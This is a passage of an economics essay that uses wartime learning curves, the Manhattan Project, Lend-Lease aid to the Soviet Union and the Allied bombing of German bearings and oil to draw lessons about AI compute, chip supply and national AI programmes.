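The war reduced both problems. The military ordered what it needed to win, with little regard for price, and production rose and fell with the fighting instead of growing steadily. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. We would expect this if experience mattered more than the current scale of production, because cumulative production was still increasing. We would also expect it if productivity simply improved with time, which is why Lafond and colleagues needed many products with different histories.

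They assembled three sets of data. The table gives their estimates, with the effect of each doubling calculated from their coefficients.

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall with each doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
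| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

In the first row, for example, b is 0.217 and experience grew by 20.1 percent a month, so experience accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall and time accounts for the other 2.2. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside technological progress were both important, "in roughly similar proportions".

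The even split is uncertain. In the contract-price data, the effect of experience disappears when each branch is allowed its own time trend, though the estimates become very imprecise. The results also depend on guesses about how much experience firms had before the war. Lafond and colleagues say that no plausible guess would raise the share due to time above about 70 percent.

"Experience" here also includes any investment or research that grew along with a product's cumulative output, which the 2020 paper does not separate from learning on the job. This matters most for the labour-hours data, because a new machine can reduce labour by much more than it reduces total cost. The two thirds credited to experience in the first row is therefore consistent with Thompson's finding that equipment explained much of the improvement at the shipyards.

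The same difficulty affects estimates of AI progress that explain test scores by training compute and calendar time, because the two have risen together. Adding more models to the data won't help much if they follow the same trend. Researchers need cases where compute stops growing while time passes, or jumps while methods stay the same. DeepSeek's progress from V3 to V3.2 on nearly constant training compute comes fairly close to the first kind, although its experimental compute may have grown. A slowdown in chip supply that affected developers unequally would provide a better test, much as uneven wartime orders did for factories.

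### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

Writers on AI have mostly used the Manhattan Project to argue about what governments will or should do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take control of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site while the country built a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AI with general human-level abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

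Critics reply that the atomic bomb was an exception among military technologies. Electricity, steel and computers are essential to modern armies, but private companies developed and supplied most of them, with the government as one customer among many. A state can buy such goods openly and keep only the last steps of making a weapon secret. On this view, the comparison with the bomb holds only if an AI model is itself a weapon, rather than something closer to a general industrial input that others have to adapt to each use. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that an openly declared race for control would push rival states towards sabotage.

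The history of the Manhattan Project shows that an input can cost little and still be essential. It also supports Aschenbrenner's assumption that a national AI programme would need vast industrial capacity as well as a small group of researchers. We can't use it to estimate how much each contributes to AI progress, because AI development has different buyers and goals from the bomb project.

The Manhattan Project had one buyer, which could borrow silver from another department, move scarce workers and run rival uranium processes one after another. AI developers compete for the same memory and packaging, so when one gets more, the others usually get less. They also duplicate much research that a single project could share. But competition lets several firms test different approaches without one official choosing between them. The Manhattan Project cost about $45 billion in today's money, slightly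 less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

The goal was also fixed. The bomb project needed a few bombs before the end of the war, and a Liberty ship built in 1944 did much the same job as one built in 1941. Lafond and colleagues warn that their results may apply less well to products whose designs keep changing. AI developers use much of any saving to train a more capable model instead of making the old one more cheaply. Extra chips and better methods stay useful because no model is the finished product, so an input that has just stopped being the bottleneck can become one again with the next model.

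## Lend-Lease supplies and the bombing of German ball bearings and oil

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain sent supplies to the Soviet Union and bombed the factories that supplied the German army. At their peak, the deliveries equalled only about 10 percent of Soviet national product, but they included much of what the Red Army needed for transport. American raids cut output at Germany's main ball-bearing centre by two thirds but barely affected weapons production. Raids on oil plants a year later left German aircraft and tanks short of fuel. An input's average share of output is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding or removing a lot of it.

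### What 4 percent measured

Lend-Lease was the American programme of wartime aid to allies. For the Soviet Union it began as a credit in November 1941 and became in effect a gift the following year. The United States sent goods worth about $10.7 billion, and Britain added about $1.3 billion.

Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Soviet wartime planning, played down this aid in a book that appeared in English in 1948, putting Allied deliveries at only about 4 percent of domestic production. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1993) points out in a draft conference paper, *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945*, that Voznesensky was comparing deliveries of industrial goods with Soviet industrial output. Voznesensky also left it unclear whether he meant 1942 and 1943 or the whole war. Later writers often quoted the 4 percent as if it covered all Allied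 aid and the whole Soviet economy. According to the Russian website Bessmertny Barak, Voznesensky had originally planned to describe the aid more fully.

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron made three objections in 1948. Deliveries had not yet peaked in 1942 and 1943. Soviet output figures included some goods twice, for example once as steel and again as part of a tank. The official exchange rate undervalued imports. It valued a dollar at 5.3 rubles, whereas Harrison estimates that a dollar's worth of American vehicles would have cost about 9 rubles at 1937 Soviet prices.

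Harrison revised his earlier estimates downwards in *The Soviet Union* (1998). The table gives both versions, with the share of defence spending calculated from the later one. Net imports include a little ordinary trade as well as aid.

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net imports as a share of national product, 1993 draft | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Net imports as a share of national product, 1998 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
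| Net imports compared with defence spending, 1998 | 8% | 17% | 20% |
| American Lend-Lease shipments ($ billion) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The later figure for 1942 is close to Voznesensky's 4 percent, though the two measure different things. Four percent is much too low as a share of the whole economy in 1943 or 1944.

The 10 percent figure understates how much the aid mattered, because the Soviet Union had so little to spare. In 1943 it produced goods and services worth 185 billion rubles (at 1937 prices), imported another 19 billion and spent 113 billion on defence, which left 91 billion for everything else. Without the imports, the same defence spending would have left 72 billion, or 21 percent less. Household consumption per worker had already fallen to about three fifths of its 1940 level, and people were starving.

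### Trucks, fuel and food

Soviet factories made most of the army's weapons, but the country relied heavily on imports to move and feed its troops. Weapons and other military goods made up 51 percent of American exports to the Soviet Union in 1942 and 31 percent in 1944. In 1944, imports provided about an eighth of the army's equipment by value and a quarter of its food and fuel.

The shares were much higher for some goods. The railway figures below come from Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, and the others come from a Soviet planning report that Harrison found in the archives.

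| Good | Lend-Lease deliveries compared with Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Locomotives, whole war | 1,900 against 92 |
| Railway cars, whole war | 11,075 against 1,087 |
| Animal fats, 1944 | 58% |
| Aircraft fuel, 1944 | 37% |
| Meat products, 1944 | 33% |
| Rolled steel, 1944 | 8% |

The planners listed only goods that they expected to run short when Lend-Lease ended, so the list is bound to show high dependence. Some of the percentages may also be shares of total supply rather than ratios to Soviet output, because the list gives natural rubber as exactly 100 percent although the country produced very little. If the aircraft fuel figure is one of them, deliveries would equal 59 percent of Soviet output instead of 37.

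The locomotive figure exaggerates Soviet dependence on American engines, because the railways still had thousands that Soviet factories had built before the war. Wartime output was also low partly because the Soviet Union chose to build tanks instead. The locomotive works at Kharkiv, for example, had become a major tank factory. Without American locomotives, the Soviet Union could have built more of its own and fewer tanks.

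Trucks mattered most when the Soviet army advanced. Trains carried supplies only as far as the end of the working railway, and trucks or horse-drawn carts took them the rest of the way to the troops. Horses were slow, and the army also had to transport their fodder. The United States sent hundreds of thousands of trucks. Harrison thinks Soviet industry had no spare capacity to mass-produce reliable vehicles at short notice.

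The trucks were valuable partly because other supplies came with them. The trucks needed good fuel, and fast-moving units needed radios to coordinate and packaged food that would last for days. Small amounts of American fuel additives made a much larger supply of Soviet petrol more powerful. Aluminium made up only about 1.5 percent of American exports to the Soviet Union by value, but historians count it among the critical shortages the aid filled.

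Some imports were of little use at first. Western observers complained that machines were rusting beside Soviet railway lines, which Harrison attributes to a lack of factory buildings and workers to use them. British and American tanks and aircraft were often badly suited to the conditions and to the men who operated them, so they probably added less to the army's strength than the trucks did.

### Before and after Stalingrad

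Most of the aid arrived too late to explain how the Red Army stopped the German advance. The Germans had lost the battle of Moscow by early 1942, and their army at Stalingrad surrendered in February 1943. Only 15 percent of American Lend-Lease shipments, by value, left before 1943. Nearly three quarters left after June 1943, the month before the battle of Kursk, Germany's last big offensive in the east.

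The early deliveries also fell far short of what Soviet officials expected. Their 1942 budget included about 6.5 billion rubles of Lend-Lease credits, but they recorded only 3.8 billion. Even a small amount of aid can be valuable in a crisis, and the war strained the Soviet economy most in 1942. But Soviet production and Soviet soldiers were clearly the main reasons the Germans were stopped.

The larger deliveries came when the Red Army was trying to drive the Germans out. Soviet output began to recover in 1943, but Harrison judged that the rapid growth in aid was also necessary for that year's counteroffensive. An average over the whole war would not show this change, because the army needed different things to advance hundreds of miles than to hold a line.

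### Whether the Soviet Union could have done without it

Official Soviet historians called the aid "highly insignificant". In 1984 the British historian Robert Munting described its effect as minor, relying partly on the 4 percent figure. But the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* claims that American aid "tipped the scales" and made the Soviet victory possible. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, asked readers of his memoirs to imagine the advance from Stalingrad to Berlin without American trucks. Robert Huhn Jones, who wrote a 1969 history of the programme, saw no use in comparing fuel shipments with Soviet production.

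Harrison criticises both sides for ignoring how the Soviet Union would have adapted. Many Western historians assumed that nothing could have replaced the imported supplies. Without aid, he argues, the army would have relied more on horses, messengers, dried fish and stale bread. It would have moved more slowly and fought less well, perhaps only to a stalemate. He also faults the Soviet claim that little would have changed, because it ignores how much less effective the army would have been with these substitutes.

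In the 1993 draft, Harrison also estimated how much of the aid strengthened the military. He found that about 49 percent of the additional resources available to the economy in 1943 and 1944, compared with 1942, went to defence, whatever their source. If the Soviet government would have divided a loss of aid in the same way, each dollar of aid raised defence spending by about 50 cents. The rest fed civilians and maintained machinery.

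The same calculation with his 1998 figures gives only about 28 cents. Over the two years, total resources exceeded the 1942 level by a combined 98 billion rubles, and defence spending exceeded it by 28 billion. Both estimates assume that the Soviet Union would have produced as much without aid, which is unlikely if more workers had starved or the army had recovered less territory. They also don't account for the difference in quality between an American truck and a horse and cart of the same value. Still, they suggest that a good part of a shipment's effect may have come from the Soviet goods and workers it freed for other uses.

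National accounts treat the aid as a gift from a rich country to a poor one, but that is only one way to divide the credit. The historian Alan Milward observed that when a British crew fought in an American tank, it made at least as much sense to charge the United States for the crew as Britain for the tank. This applies even more strongly to the Soviet Union, which lost about 15 percent of its prewar population in excess deaths, compared with 0.2 percent for the United States. Measures of deliveries as a share of output leave out that contribution.

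### The raids on Schweinfurt

Bombing, by contrast, removes supplies, and economists helped choose the targets. The CIA's *Waging Economic Warfare London* describes a wartime unit of mainly economists that set criteria for choosing between groups of targets. Harrison and Voth (2025) explain in *War of attrition* that American planners drew on Wassily Leontief's studies of how much each industry buys from every other. The planners looked for goods that many war industries needed. Ball bearings, which reduce friction between moving parts in engines and other machines, became a standard example.

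About half of Germany's bearings came from factories around the town of Schweinfurt. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which examined captured records and questioned German officials, 200 American bombers attacked them on 17 August 1943. In September, the factories produced 35 percent as much as before the raid. If the rest of the industry kept working normally, Germany lost about a third of its supply that month.

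The Americans lost 36 of the 200 aircraft in that raid. They returned with 228 on 14 October and lost 62, and another 138 came back damaged. At that loss rate of 27 percent, a force would lose almost half its bombers in two missions. The Americans suspended unescorted raids deep into Germany and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had "any measurable effect on essential war production". It gave several reasons. The Germans had substantial stocks, and they redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could. They put one man in charge of the industry, gave him priority for workers and materials, and spread production over more sites. The bombs also damaged buildings much more than the machines inside. Germany could also buy bearings from neutral Sweden.

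Fast rebuilding cannot be the main explanation, because bearing production did not return to its earlier level until the autumn of 1944, about a year after the raids. Stocks and redesign must have covered much of the shortfall. Many German factories were also working only one shift a day, so the economy had unused machines and could move workers to repairs. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), a member of the Survey's staff recalled that British raids on Hamburg also made workers from the city's banks, shops and restaurants available to its shipyards.

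The Survey's finding covers only weapons production. The raids also forced Germany to divert men and materials from other uses to repairs. In *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, Harrison (2020) argues that Allied bombing as a whole made Germany spend heavily on defence, though on terms that did not favour the Allies. He judges that bombing had at best a small direct effect on the supply of the German war effort, except possibly through attacks on transport.

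### The attack on oil

Germany had almost no oil of its own and had prepared for a blockade by building plants that made fuel from coal. Thirteen of these plants made almost all of its aviation fuel, and three newer ones made the rest. The plants were a successful substitute for imported oil, but they concentrated production in a few large sites within reach of Allied bombers.

The Americans began attacking Germany's synthetic oil plants on 12 May 1944. The plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel output fell even more steeply.

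| Month in 1944 | Aviation fuel from synthetic plants (tons) | Compared with April |
|---|---|---|
| April | 175,000 | 100% |
| July | 30,000 | 17% |
| September | 5,000 | 3% |

The Germans repaired these plants as energetically as they had the bearing factories, with up to 350,000 workers, but the Allies kept bombing them. The largest plant, Leuna, stopped after the first raid and was partly working again about 10 days later. A second raid hit it on 28 May, and by early July it had recovered to 75 percent of capacity. Raids on 7 and 20 July shut it again, and further attacks kept it closed from the end of July until the middle of October. Its output averaged 9 percent of capacity over the whole campaign. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,000 tons of bombs on it, compared with about 12,000 tons in all the raids on the bearing industry.

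From May, Germany used more oil than it produced, and its stocks were practically gone within six months. It kept some aircraft flying by cutting pilot training and testing new engines for half an hour instead of two hours, which saved fuel. For the Ardennes offensive in December 1944, the army planned to capture Allied fuel. When that failed, many tank units ran out of petrol. In early 1945 Germany gathered 1,200 tanks to stop a Soviet advance on the Vistula, but lack of fuel immobilised them and Soviet forces overran them.

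The raids also damaged industries that the Allies had not targeted. The oil plants made most of Germany's nitrogen, which it needed for fertiliser and explosives, and monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000. Germany kept explosives factories supplied at first by giving less nitrogen to farmers. By the end of 1944 it had used up this reserve, and factories were filling shells partly with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because its hydrogen came from Leuna.

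American fighters had already done much to defeat the German air force by the spring of 1944, after new long-range models could escort the bombers all the way to their targets. The fuel shortage caused by the oil raids then made recovery much harder. In September 1944, German industry delivered a record 3,375 fighters but made only 5,000 tons of aviation fuel. The Survey could not establish what happened to all those fighters, but few of them appeared in combat.

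The two campaigns are therefore an imperfect comparison of bearings and oil as targets. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, over three times as much as in all of 1943, and faced weaker opposition. Equally heavy and frequent raids on Schweinfurt might have done much more damage. Harrison concludes from cases like these that attacks on an enemy's economy usually complement fighting rather than replace it. The oil campaign fits this view, because the Allies had to win control of the air before they could keep the plants shut.

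### Olson's argument that no good is essential

The American economist Mancur Olson used the bombing of Schweinfurt to criticise the idea of an essential good, in work published in 1962 and 1963 and described in a VoxEU column. Olson pointed out that German industry had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings, which have no balls, would have done. When supplies fell, it could save the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them. The target planners had in effect assumed that each tank or aircraft required a fixed number of ball bearings, so that losing a third of them would eventually cut weapons production by a third.

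Olson argued that particular uses of a good can be necessary, but not the good itself. He applied this even to food. Before the war, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, but calorie consumption per person stayed about the same because British farmers grew more and people ate more bread and potatoes.

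Olson reasoned that when a good is scarce, people cut its least important uses first, so the last dollar's worth of food is worth about as much as the last dollar's worth of anything else. Hulten's theorem relies on the same reasoning, and both become unreliable when the loss is large. Olson recognised this limit and thought an economy could adapt if it was rich enough to have many unimportant uses for the good and kept enough of it for the important ones. He gave German oil in 1944 and 1945 as a case where the loss was too great.

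The bearing raids support Olson's argument well. The oil campaign supports his account of the argument's limits, since Germany cut back on training, testing and fertiliser before fuel and explosives ran short at the front. But if every failure to adapt counts as a case where too much was lost, no result could prove the argument wrong. To be useful for prediction, it needs a threshold, set in advance, for how much loss is too much.

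Lend-Lease shows the same process in reverse. The American government sent the aid to strengthen Soviet fighting power, but could not stop the Soviet government from moving its own resources to other uses. Sending a good the recipient can easily make has much the same effect as sending money. The form of the aid matters more when the recipient cannot make the good quickly, as with trucks.

### When one input is decisive

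Losing an input does the most harm when stocks are small, substitutes are poor, rebuilding is slow and the pressure continues. Germany's bearings and aviation fuel differed on nearly all these points.

| | Ball bearings, 1943 | Aviation fuel, 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost | About a third | 97% by September |
| Stocks | Substantial | Nearly gone in six months |
| Substitutes | Plain bearings for many uses | Almost none |
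| Rebuilding | Dispersed to other sites, most machines usable | Fast repairs, but plants too large to disperse easily |
| Pressure | Four-month pause after October | Repeated raids |

These conditions reinforce each other. Suppose an army receives and uses 100 units of a part each month and has 200 in store. If it loses a third of its deliveries, the store will last six months. If it also finds ways to use 20 percent less, the monthly shortfall drops from 33 units to 13 and the store lasts 15 months, which may be long enough to rebuild the factory. If it loses 97 percent of its deliveries, the same savings leave a shortfall of 77 units a month, and the store runs out in less than three months.

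ASML's EUV lithography machines clearly meet two of the conditions, because nobody else makes them and a rival would need many years to catch up. Chip makers can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, as Chinese firms have done under export controls, but this is slower and wastes more chips. Chip factories already own many EUV machines, which can run for years with spare parts and maintenance. If deliveries of new machines stopped, the growth of chip production would be limited long before current output fell. Output would fall much sooner if spare parts and maintenance stopped too.

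High-bandwidth memory is more like fuel in that every new AI chip needs its own supply. Stocks are probably small and new factories are slow to build, so a complete loss of supply would stop most AI chip production within months. A partial loss would do less harm, because chip designers and memory makers can adapt, as they have in the present shortage. A market shortage also differs from a bombing campaign because nobody attacks the new factories as they open.

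Chips already in data centres would keep working in either case, whereas an aircraft burns its fuel in a single flight. The damage to AI developers would still grow quickly. If the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have been, a year without new chips would leave developers with 40 percent of the computing power they would otherwise have had, and two years would leave them with 16 percent.
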